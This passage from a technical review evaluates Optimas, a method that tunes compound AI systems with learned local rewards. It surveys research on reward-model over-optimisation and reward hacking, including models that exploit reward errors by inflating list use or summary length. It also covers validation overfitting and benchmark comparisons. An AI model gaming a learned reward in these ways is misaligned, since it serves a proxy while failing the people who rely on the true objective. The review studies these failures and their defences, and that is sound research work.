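### No run without adaptation

Wu and colleagues tested how much new data adaptation needs by varying the number of new inputs per update on HotpotQA:

| New inputs per update | Final F1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.277 |
| 20 | 0.282 |
| 30 | 0.266 |
| 40 | 0.253 |

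They conclude that performance improves up to about 20 inputs and then levels off or declines slightly. The data are too weak to support this, because the best and worst scores differ by only 0.029, less than the possible standard error of a single score. There is also no obvious reason why 40 new inputs should be worse than 20. As in the test with more prompt candidates, all four scores are below the untuned pipeline's 0.338. The score for 20 inputs is identical to the score for three prompt candidates, so the two tables probably share a run.

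Wu and colleagues kept adaptation on in every run, so its contribution is unmeasured. If ten new inputs work as well as 40, a little adaptation may be enough, or such a short tuning process may not need any. They also give only one ranking accuracy figure per system, which doesn't show how accuracy changes during tuning.

A better experiment would compare runs with 0 and 20 new inputs, repeat each several times, and measure the ranking accuracy of every local reward after each accepted change. That would show how quickly the rewards go stale and whether adaptation restores their accuracy.

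### Evidence from single models

Experiments on single language models provide better evidence that learned rewards go stale and that new data can restore them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each new reward model learned from all the human comparisons collected so far. The table shows how often four of them agreed with the human choice on successive batches of data from 2024:

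| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was right 72.5% of the time on its own batch but only 57.2% on the next one, less than a month later. Guessing would score 50%. Adding the new data restored accuracy on the new batches and lowered it by at most one percentage point on any older batch. The users' conversations and the questions put to annotators also changed over time, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of changing the chat model.

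Regular retraining did not prevent over-optimisation between updates. Nie and colleagues compared each version of the chat model with earlier responses using two reward models, one trained on user conversations and one on internal tests. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% under the first reward model but only 43.7% under the second. In a test on real users, "engagement depth", one of the two measures Meta wanted to raise, fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning sign.

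In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated retraining under controlled conditions. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a language model against a reward learned from human preferences. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for the humans. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected preferences on the latest language model's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy reward, and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

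The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. After one round, the gold score became negative once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive at that distance. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

Training each proxy on the preferences from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well but was still clearly better than running a single round. The gold model never changed, so every old label stayed correct, and the same is roughly true of the human judgments in *CharacterFlywheel*. Both studies are therefore good evidence for keeping a large buffer of old comparisons when the inputs or outputs are new, but they don't cover the case where a downstream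 change has made those comparisons wrong.

Wolf and colleagues also found that a model is hard to repair once it has over-optimised. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable approach. When they continued from the latest model, it over-optimised in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Optimas continues from its current configuration, which is the riskier choice for the trainable weights in the Amazon system. But its reinforcement learning runs are short, and it discards changes that fail a test on the whole system, so the comparison probably overstates the risk.

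Alternating between updating the reward and updating the model is not guaranteed to converge in general. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that would guarantee convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward caused only a small change in the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition, and prompt search almost certainly does, because a tiny change in two prompts' average rewards can switch the system from one prompt to the other.

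### A reward that works only for the component it was trained with

A local reward that is updated as a component changes may be accurate only for outputs like those the component now produces. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by training a reward alongside an agent, using comparisons of that agent's behaviour. They then froze the reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

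In one experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the original agent trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. Longer training produced a better original agent but a reward that was worse at training new ones. This is probably because a well-trained agent rarely behaves badly, so nearly all the comparisons were between good attempts. The reward therefore learned little about how to rank bad behaviour, which is most of what a new agent does at first.

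A second experiment used a simple world of two rooms, where agents earned rewards for staying in one of them. The original agents seldom visited the other room, and the learned reward sometimes gave that room a high score by accident. Some of the new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward models solved the problem, because the models rarely made the same error. Training the original agent for longer had no clear effect in this world. McKinney and colleagues warn that remedies that work in these toy tasks may not work at larger scale.

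For a compound system, the results suggest that an engineer who replaces GPT-4o-mini with another model in the hint generator should collect new comparisons before tuning it, even if the old local reward was working well. They also give another reason to keep some old pairs, since early comparisons include weaker outputs that a well-tuned component no longer produces. Giving old pairs less weight removes outdated labels faster, but it also makes the reward worse at identifying bad outputs.

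### Errors that new comparisons don't reveal

Adaptation corrects an error only if the new comparisons include outputs that the reward scores wrongly. Like the initial training data, small batches usually miss rare outputs. If the hint generator's local reward overrates two-word hints and the current prompt produces them 1% of the time, ten new pairs have only an 18% chance of including at least one.

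The error can persist even after the component starts producing these hints. Suppose the new prompt passes the whole-system test by luck, and every hint is now two words long. The next batch compares two-word hints with one another, and most of these comparisons tie because both hints are useless. The buffer holds only comparisons between longer hints. No pair compares a two-word hint with a longer one, so the reward never learns which is better.

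Wang and colleagues warn of a more general version of this problem in their survey of reward hacking. When a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. In Optimas, the reward is trained on outputs that the component produces, and it then influences which outputs the component produces next.

A simple remedy would be to take one output in each pair from the old prompt and the other from the proposed one. Optimas already runs both configurations on 20 validation questions when it decides whether to keep a change, so it has scores for such comparisons, including those that expose a bad prompt. Training on these scores would be a mistake, because the local rewards would then adapt to the questions meant to provide an independent check. An engineer would need to set aside separate questions for training and pay for the extra runs.

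## Limits on each update and tests on the whole system

Fresh comparisons don't remove every error from a local reward, so Optimas also keeps each update small and tests every changed configuration on the whole system before keeping it. It could add KL divergence penalties and ensembles of reward models, which engineers use when training single language models. Small updates and penalties limit the damage from a wrong reward but don't show that it is wrong. The whole-system test can detect a large loss, but with only 20 questions it misses many small ones.

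### A trust region replaced by a few steps

Wu and colleagues define each update as a maximisation with a limit on how far the configuration can move:

$$\mathbf{v}_k^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{v}_k} \; \mathbb{E}_{x_k}\left[r_k(x_k, C_k(x_k; \mathbf{v}_k))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\mathbf{v}_k, \mathbf{v}_k^t) \le \delta.$$

Here $C_k(x_k; \mathbf{v}_k)$ is the component's output, $d$ measures the distance between two configurations, and $\delta$ is the largest move allowed. The configurations within that distance form the *trust region*. The local reward was trained on outputs of the current configuration or recent ones, so it should be most reliable for similar outputs.

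Optimas restricts the number of steps instead of enforcing this limit, because it is hard to choose a $\delta$ that makes sense for both prompts and weights. By default, each update has three prompt candidates and three optimisation steps, and each round of reinforcement learning in the Amazon system makes three passes through its data.

Limiting the number of update steps usually keeps the change to a model's weights small, but it doesn't do the same for a prompt or a setting. One new prompt can alter every output, and the retriever can go from returning 1 passage to returning 25 in a single step. Limiting how much the text of a prompt can change wouldn't help much either, since adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse an instruction. It would be better to limit how much the new configuration's outputs can differ from the old one's.

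A strict trust region would restrict only one update at a time, so small changes could still add up, though online adaptation collects fresh comparisons as it proceeds. Wu and colleagues report no experiment that varies the number of steps, so the effect of limiting each update is unknown.

### Penalties on KL divergence

In reinforcement learning on language models, engineers usually subtract a penalty instead of setting a hard limit. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective as

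$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the price of each nat of divergence. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small $\beta$ therefore shifts the model strongly towards high-scoring outputs.

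Take the hint generator from the best-of-*n* example, in which 2% of hints are overrated, scoring 0.9 but leading to an F1 of 0. Training it to the optimum with different penalties gives:

| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Overrated hints | Local reward | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2.0% | 0.47 | 0.448 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.1% | 0.48 | 0.451 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 4.6% | 0.49 | 0.453 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 14.3% | 0.56 | 0.432 |
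| 0.1 | 1.56 | 51.7% | 0.73 | 0.265 |

A strong penalty prevents a serious loss in F1, but no value of $\beta$ improves F1 by more than about 0.005, whereas choosing the best of five hints raised it to 0.51. Unlike best-of-5, the penalty doesn't limit how much more likely a single output can become, so the optimiser can concentrate all its divergence on the highest-scoring outputs.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³. A model can raise its average reward by at least about 1 if one in every *t* of its outputs has an error that large. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, and compares it with a light-tailed case in which the chance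 of an error larger than *t* is $e^{-t}$:

| Size of error (*t*) | Share of outputs changed | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same extra reward with almost no divergence by exploiting ever larger and rarer errors. Nearly all its outputs stay the same, so the true reward doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

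If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty makes the true reward rise without limit, provided it has no upper bound. Light tails are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the learned reward is wrong only for outputs within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the highest scores go to middling outputs with large errors. The paper states that the true quality of the selected outputs tends to 0. It should tend to 1, because the best of the middling outputs need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Either way, true quality stops improving as the penalty weakens.

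Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores were roughly normal. The evidence from random strings of tokens was less clear. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They suggest that Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation because errors depend on quality.

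Heavy tails are probably not the main danger for Optimas either. Accuracy and F1 can't exceed 1, and an engineer could also cap the local rewards, which would rule out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. But in the hint example, optimising the local rewards lowers F1 even though they never exceed 0.9.

### Ensembles of reward models

A KL penalty discourages changes to the policy whether or not the reward model scores them accurately. An ensemble is meant to identify doubtful scores by comparing those of several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger gold model supplied the true reward. Each ensemble had five models that differed only in their random seeds.

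In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented visible over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The mean did over-optimise with these labels. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

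Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They compared ensembles of reward models that shared the same pretraining with ensembles of separately pretrained ones. On a summarisation task, best-of-*n* sampling with a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining.

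Some exploits received high scores from every member of the ensemble, because the members had learned the same patterns from the same data and extended them in the same wrong direction. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy.

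More recent work explains how much an ensemble can achieve. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula, in which $r$ varies across the ensemble's members:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

If three members score a hint 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the result is close to the mean of 0.7 when $\beta$ is very large, 0.61 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and close to the minimum of 0.3 when $\beta$ is nearly zero. The variance penalty approximates the formula.

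None of these rules removes a shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained model converges to the one that suits the members' average reward, including any bias they have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the number is

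$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

In their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of 0.56 between judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab also show that disagreement among the judges can't be used to detect an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases, and in a compound system, running the whole pipeline provides such evidence about the local rewards.

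Averaging the judges' scores still helps. In a test on 120 maths questions, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers from a small model. Choosing by the mean score of all five gave a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average, and none of the more complex rules clearly did better than the mean. The model rarely solved the problems, so the test could have missed modest differences.

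An ensemble would take little extra compute in Optimas, whose local rewards already share one large model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three scoring heads on one shared model performed about as well as three separate reward models. Taking the minimum of the members' scores would need care, however, because Optimas's loss stays the same when a constant is added to all of a reward's scores for a question. If one member scores two hints 5.2 and 5.0 and another scores them 0.1 and 0.3, the minimum always comes from the second member. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because added constants don't change which output has the highest mean.

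The main limitation would remain, because every head would learn from the same comparisons. If a change to the answer generator made those comparisons outdated, all the heads would be wrong together.

Adding a reward for something else, such as brevity, can do harm and does not make an ensemble. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. The model solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts when they added the two rewards together, and 58.1% when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers.

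### Whether cautious early training helps later

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that models that stayed closer to their starting point in early training were less safe to optimise later against a learned reward, contrary to what engineers might expect. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on a fixed set of preferences, using three levels of caution. They then trained each version online on grade-school maths problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward, and measured its accuracy separately.

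Their measure of damage starts from a gap, the proxy reward minus the accuracy, after dividing each by the size of its own starting value. They then add up the gap over the whole run, counting only the periods when it is positive:

| Caution in DPO ($\beta$) | Damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that cautious training makes a model's responses less varied. The responses then fall in a narrow region where the reward models disagree, and online training quickly exploits those reward models' errors.

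The evidence for this is weak. The study has one run at each of three levels, and three results would come out in this order by chance one time in six. The models had nearly identical entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, at about 0.81 to 0.82. The paper's proof also implies that entropy rises with caution, which contradicts the proposed mechanism.

The measure of damage is also a problem. The gap was usually negative and reached about −3 million in the least cautious run, probably because a starting value was close to zero. Different starting values could also make the three totals hard to compare. The penalty during online training also increased with the same $\beta$, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early caution. The paper doesn't give the three models' final accuracies, which would be the simplest evidence of harm.

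The study therefore doesn't show that caution backfires, but its more modest point that early caution doesn't guarantee later safety is reasonable. Optimas still needs tests in later rounds of tuning, even if the first round was careful.

### The validation gate

Optimas's last safeguard is a *validation gate*. After tuning a component, Optimas runs the new configuration on 20 held-out questions and keeps the change only if the total global reward is strictly higher than before. Unlike the other safeguards, the gate doesn't depend on the local reward being right, so it should catch a change that raises the local reward but lowers the global one. It can't detect harms that the global reward misses.

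How often it does so depends on the size of the change. Suppose each answer is right or wrong, as in the Amazon system, and the current configuration is right 21% of the time. If the old and new configurations' results are independent, the chances of passing are:

| True accuracy after the change | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3% |
| 19% | 36.0% |
| 21% (no change) | 42.3% |
| 24% | 51.5% |

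The gate usually rejects a change that halves accuracy, but it accepts more than a third of changes that lower accuracy from 21% to 19%. It also rejects nearly half of changes that raise accuracy to 24%, an improvement as large as the total gain Optimas achieved on Amazon.

These figures are too pessimistic if the two versions tend to get the same questions right. Optimas uses the same 20 questions for both, so a hard question counts against both equally. Only the questions on which the results differ affect the decision, and the change passes if it gains more right answers than it loses. The chances of passing then depend on how often the results differ:

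| Questions with different results | Passes when accuracy falls to 19% | Passes when accuracy rises to 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 32–35% (independent results) | 36.0% | 51.5% |
| 20% | 32.3% | 51.8% |
| 4–5% | 10.7% | 48.9% |

Testing both versions on the same questions mostly helps by blocking harmful changes. It doesn't help good changes pass, because when the two versions rarely differ, they often tie, and the gate rejects ties. The benefit is also smaller if the language models' answers vary a lot from run to run, since even an unchanged system would get different questions right each time.

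Whether the gate is good enough also depends on the changes proposed using the local rewards. Suppose a quarter of these changes raise accuracy to 24% and the rest lower it to 19%. If the results before and after a change are independent, only 32% of accepted changes are improvements, and the average accepted change lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. If the results differ on only 4–5% of questions, 60% of accepted changes are improvements, and the average accepted change raises accuracy by 1.0 point. A noisy gate can therefore work well when the local rewards are accurate but fail when they are poor, which is when the gate matters most.

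A larger test would be more reliable but would take more runs. To accept an improvement from 21% to 24% nine times out of ten, the gate would need about 670 questions if the old and new systems' results were independent, or about 120 if their results differed on 5% of questions. The whole Amazon tuning process took about 310 runs.

Small tests can miss important differences between systems in prompt search. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two versions of a system both scored 66.7% on 24 development examples but differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out ones. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared a gate that filters new prompts with accepting every new prompt. The gate made no significant difference with one new prompt per step but clearly improved results with five. The paper attributes this improvement mainly to having more chances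 of finding a good prompt.

### Overfitting the validation questions

Optimas uses the same 20 questions at every test, so the search can gradually adapt to them even if the optimiser never has access to the questions. Each test is another chance for a new configuration to score unusually well on those 20, and the gate keeps the configurations that do.

The Amazon run had seven tests. If none of the seven changes moved true accuracy from 21%, and the results were independent, there would still be an 82% chance that at least one would pass, and the best validation score would average about 34%. Later changes would then have to beat a score that was partly luck. Wu and colleagues count only enough runs to test the new version each time, so Optimas probably stores the old version's score instead of measuring it again. A real improvement could therefore fail because an earlier change had been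 lucky.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in the prompt search GEPA. The researchers restarted GEPA from its own best program on two tasks. With 16 validation questions, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

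The effect is sometimes smaller. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts improved validation accuracy by an average of 7.9 points and test accuracy by 5.2. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tested how well language models improve the software around an AI agent. In 115 of 162 runs, the final test score was below the best validation score, though harder test questions could also explain this.

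*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) judges whether a gain is likely to be real by comparing it with what chance alone would produce. On HotpotQA, GEPA tested nine candidates on 100 questions, and the best one gained 1.3 points. The best of nine equally good candidates would typically appear to gain 2.6 points, so this result was weak evidence of any improvement. On a set of maths problems, GEPA gained 6.0 points with three candidates. Chance alone would produce a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time, and the improvement carried over to new questions.

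Optimas's results fit this pattern. In a discussion of three of the five systems, Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.7% on the validation sets. On the test questions, even the three systems that improved most gained only 31% on average. Overfitting could explain part of the difference, but chance and differences between the question sets could also contribute.

### Requiring a minimum improvement

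Organisers of machine learning competitions face the same problem, because entrants can submit many models and use the scores to fit the hidden test data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a rule that limits what entrants learn from each score. If a new score beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin $\eta$, the leaderboard shows it rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

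Small score differences are mostly noise, and hiding them stops an entrant from building up an advantage from many lucky ones. It also limits how many improvements an entrant can see. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, that limit is about ten, however many models they submit, so the scores reveal little about the test data.

Optimas's gate resembles a Ladder with a margin of zero. An engineer could raise the margin by requiring, say, at least three more right answers out of 20. If results are independent, the chance that at least one of seven worthless changes passes would fall from 82% to 51%. Changes that lower accuracy from 21% to 19% would pass 12% of the time instead of 36%. But changes that raise accuracy to 24% would pass only 23% of the time, so the system would improve more slowly.

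A margin doesn't make a small test more informative. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed to keep the Ladder's error below $\epsilon$ is roughly proportional to $M/\epsilon^3$, where $M$ is the number of accounts an entrant uses. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many questions. Running Optimas several times on the same questions and keeping the best result would be like using several accounts.

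The HotpotQA validation set has 250 questions and the gate uses 20, so an engineer could start by using more of them. The engineer could also draw fresh questions for each test, which prevents overfitting to any one set but requires running the old configuration again as well as the new one. In either case, the engineer needs a separate set of questions that the search never uses to measure the final result.

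## How well optimising local rewards has worked in experiments

Optimas raised the test scores of all five compound systems that Wu and colleagues tried it on. The gains were large on three systems but amounted to only a few test questions on the other two. Not all of the improvement came from local rewards. Later methods that learn a reward for each stage or message have also improved results, mostly by choosing among outputs instead of changing the components.

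### Scores before and after

Wu and colleagues compared Optimas with five other ways to tune a system:

- DSPy searches for better prompts for the components, using the final score.
- TextGrad has a language model criticise the system's outputs and rewrites prompts in response.
- LLMSelector chooses a language model for each component and leaves everything else alone.
- REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, adjusts model weights using the global reward.
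- Hierarchical behaviour cloning trains components to imitate outputs that led to good results.

LLMSelector could only run on PubMedQA, and REINFORCE only on Amazon. The table shows the best of the five on each system:

| System | Test items | Metric | Untuned | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 | Accuracy | 21.21 | 21.89 (REINFORCE) | 24.24 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | Accuracy | 57.46 | 67.93 (LLMSelector) | 69.13 |
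| STaRK-Prime | 96 | Mean reciprocal rank | 40.73 | 41.40 (DSPy) | 50.54 |
| HotpotQA | 100 | F1 | 33.80 | 44.90 (DSPy) | 50.48 |
| BigCodeBench | 70 | Pass rate | 36.67 | 35.71 (TextGrad) | 38.92 |

Mean reciprocal rank scores a search 1 if the first correct item is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. TextGrad lowered the score on four of them, and DSPy lowered it on Amazon and BigCodeBench.

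On Amazon, Optimas got three more recommendations right out of 99 than the untuned system. The published scores look like averages of three runs. If so, and if the ± figures are standard deviations, Optimas got 23, 24 and 25 right, while the untuned system got either 16, 22 and 25 or 17, 20 and 26. In both cases, the untuned system's best run would match or beat Optimas's best. On BigCodeBench, the gain is between one and two tasks out of 70. Neither result on its own is good evidence of an improvement.

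The other three gains are larger and so harder to attribute to chance, especially the one on PubMedQA, where Optimas answered about 58 more questions correctly out of 500. But most of that gain came from using better language models. For two of the components, Optimas could choose among seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. LLMSelector, which only chooses models, achieved 10.5 of the 11.7 points, which is six fewer correct answers than Optimas.

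The results on HotpotQA and STaRK-Prime are therefore the best evidence for Optimas. Optimas gained almost ten points on STaRK-Prime, where no other method gained as much as one. One new prompt for the component that scores documents by their text raised the validation score from 0.49 to 0.56.

### The 11.92% headline

In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues report that Optimas improves on "strong baselines" by an average of 11.92%. This is the mean of five relative gains, which don't all use the same baseline. On Amazon, the paper compares Optimas with the untuned system, which scored lower than REINFORCE. On BigCodeBench, it compares Optimas with TextGrad, which scored lower than the untuned system.

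| System | Published gain | Gain over the strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| PubMedQA | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| STaRK-Prime | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| HotpotQA | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Mean | 11.9% | 10.6% |

The correction is small, and it matters less than the average's heavy dependence on one system. Without STaRK-Prime, the corrected mean is 7.8%. These gains are relative, so 10.7% on Amazon is a gain of 2.35 percentage points.

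### What the tuning cost

Wu and colleagues gave Optimas, DSPy and TextGrad similar budgets, measured in full runs of the system:

| System | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 320 | 240 | 310 |
| PubMedQA | 700 | 660 | 520 |
| STaRK-Prime | 700 | 660 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | 2,120 | 2,090 | 2,020 |
| BigCodeBench | 180 | 280 | 210 |

Both specialised methods needed more runs or data than Optimas: LLMSelector took about 2,800 runs on PubMedQA, over five times as many, and REINFORCE needed more than three times as much data on Amazon. Optimas was only negligibly more accurate than LLMSelector, but needing so many fewer runs is a real advantage.

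The budgets are less equal than they look because they leave out some of Optimas's computation, at least on Amazon, the only system with a detailed breakdown. There, DSPy and TextGrad tuned only the last component's prompt, and Wu and colleagues counted three calls to that component as one full run. For Optimas, they counted the runs that supplied comparisons and tested new configurations, but not the component calls made to try out candidate prompts. With the default three candidates, three steps and 50 inputs, one prompt update could take 450 of these calls, or 150 full runs at three calls per run. Optimas also used about 6 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, on top of training the reward model.

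The methods also tuned different things. On Amazon, Optimas could change two models' weights as well as the prompt. Wu and colleagues also turned off DSPy's option to add worked examples to prompts, so that it optimised only instructions. This makes the comparison cleaner, but an engineer could leave the option on and might get better results. The experiments therefore support Optimas as a whole, but they don't isolate how much the local rewards contribute, because no run keeps the same optimisers and settings but scores candidates by the global reward.

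### Whether better local rewards give better systems

Wu and colleagues tested whether the quality of a local reward matters. They tuned one component in each of two systems, the candidate profiler in Amazon and the answer generator in HotpotQA, using several reward models that differed in ranking accuracy. In both systems, more accurate reward models led to higher global rewards.

This is the most direct evidence that alignment helps, though it covers only two components. The answer generator is an easy case because it comes last in the pipeline, and an engineer could compute the F1 of its output without any local reward. The candidate profiler is a better test because another component uses its output.

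The earlier sweep over the number of retrieved passages is weaker evidence for the same point. The local and global rewards put 17 of the 21 pairs of settings (81%) in the same order, compared with a ranking accuracy of 72% for the HotpotQA rewards on individual outputs. Averaging over many questions probably removes some of the noise. The best and worst settings in the sweep differ by only 3.2 points of F1, which suggests that most of the 16.7-point gain on HotpotQA came from better prompts, perhaps combined with a new number of passages.

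Hierarchical behaviour cloning shows what can happen with a poor local score. Wu and colleagues trained it on the same comparisons as Optimas, but replaced the learned reward with the similarity between the embeddings of a component's output and the preferred output. Comparisons with a larger difference in global reward count for more.

| System | Untuned | Behaviour cloning | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
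| Amazon | 21.21 | 21.55 | 24.24 |
| PubMedQA | 57.46 | 58.80 | 69.13 |
| STaRK-Prime | 40.73 | 36.95 | 50.54 |
| HotpotQA | 33.80 | 21.16 | 50.48 |
| BigCodeBench | 36.67 | 27.78 | 38.92 |

Behaviour cloning made three of the five systems worse, and the HotpotQA system's score fell by more than a third. A likely reason is that similar texts can have very different effects. A search query that names the wrong director may differ from the right query by only two words, but it will retrieve the wrong passages.

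Some of the damage may instead have come from the lack of a validation check for behaviour cloning. Wu and colleagues describe using 20 validation questions to select configurations for Optimas, DSPy and TextGrad, but they don't include behaviour cloning in that description. If it had no such check, it could have kept a harmful change. The lack of a check isn't a complete explanation, however, because TextGrad had one and still fell to 24.86 on HotpotQA.

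Wu and colleagues don't report whether the similarity score rose as the systems got worse, so the result could reflect over-optimisation or just unsuccessful training. None of their experiments optimises a learned local reward increasingly hard until the global reward starts to fall. The tests that varied the number of prompt candidates and the amount of adaptation data are too noisy to show whether such a fall would occur, and their low scores aren't comparable with the main results.

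### A later method on the same systems

No independent group appears to have replicated the Optimas results. The closest study, *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used four of the five Optimas systems and split the questions into the same training, validation and test sets. Its method extends TextGrad and has no learned rewards. A language model decides whether each criticism concerns the component's own work or the input it received, and passes criticism of the input upstream.

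| System | TextResNet | Optimas |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 46.23 | 50.48 |
| BigCodeBench | 37.86 | 38.92 |
| PubMedQA | 60.31 | 69.13 |
| STaRK-Prime | 41.75 | 50.54 |

The Optimas figures come from Wu and colleagues, because Huang and colleagues left Optimas out of their comparison. Huang and colleagues thought it unfair to compare a method that needs no training with one that relies on reward models and "expensive local annotations". The objection about annotations is mistaken, since Optimas gets its labels by running the system. Huang and colleagues' scores for DSPy, TextGrad and behaviour cloning match those of Wu and colleagues to the second decimal place. They probably copied these scores, so their study doesn't independently confirm even the baselines.

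TextResNet comes close to Optimas on HotpotQA and BigCodeBench, which suggests that much of the gain on those systems is possible without local rewards. Its results also suggest that Optimas might improve if it stopped picking components at random. TextResNet's score on HotpotQA rose from 37.71 with random picks to 46.23 when Huang and colleagues favoured the components whose own work drew the most criticisms.

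### Learned rewards for choosing among outputs

*PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that more closely resembles Optimas. In its two-stage pipeline, one language model turns a planning problem, such as a scheduling task, into mathematics, and another writes code to solve it. Each stage has its own reward model, which learns from whether the final answer was right. At each stage, the system generates several candidates and passes on the one with the highest reward. The language models are never tuned, so tuning can't make the rewards out of date.

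Fan and colleagues label a first-stage formulation good if at least one of the programs written from it works, whereas Optimas aims to compare average results. In a later experiment they wrote ten programs for each first-stage output, so an output whose programs work only 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of being labelled good.

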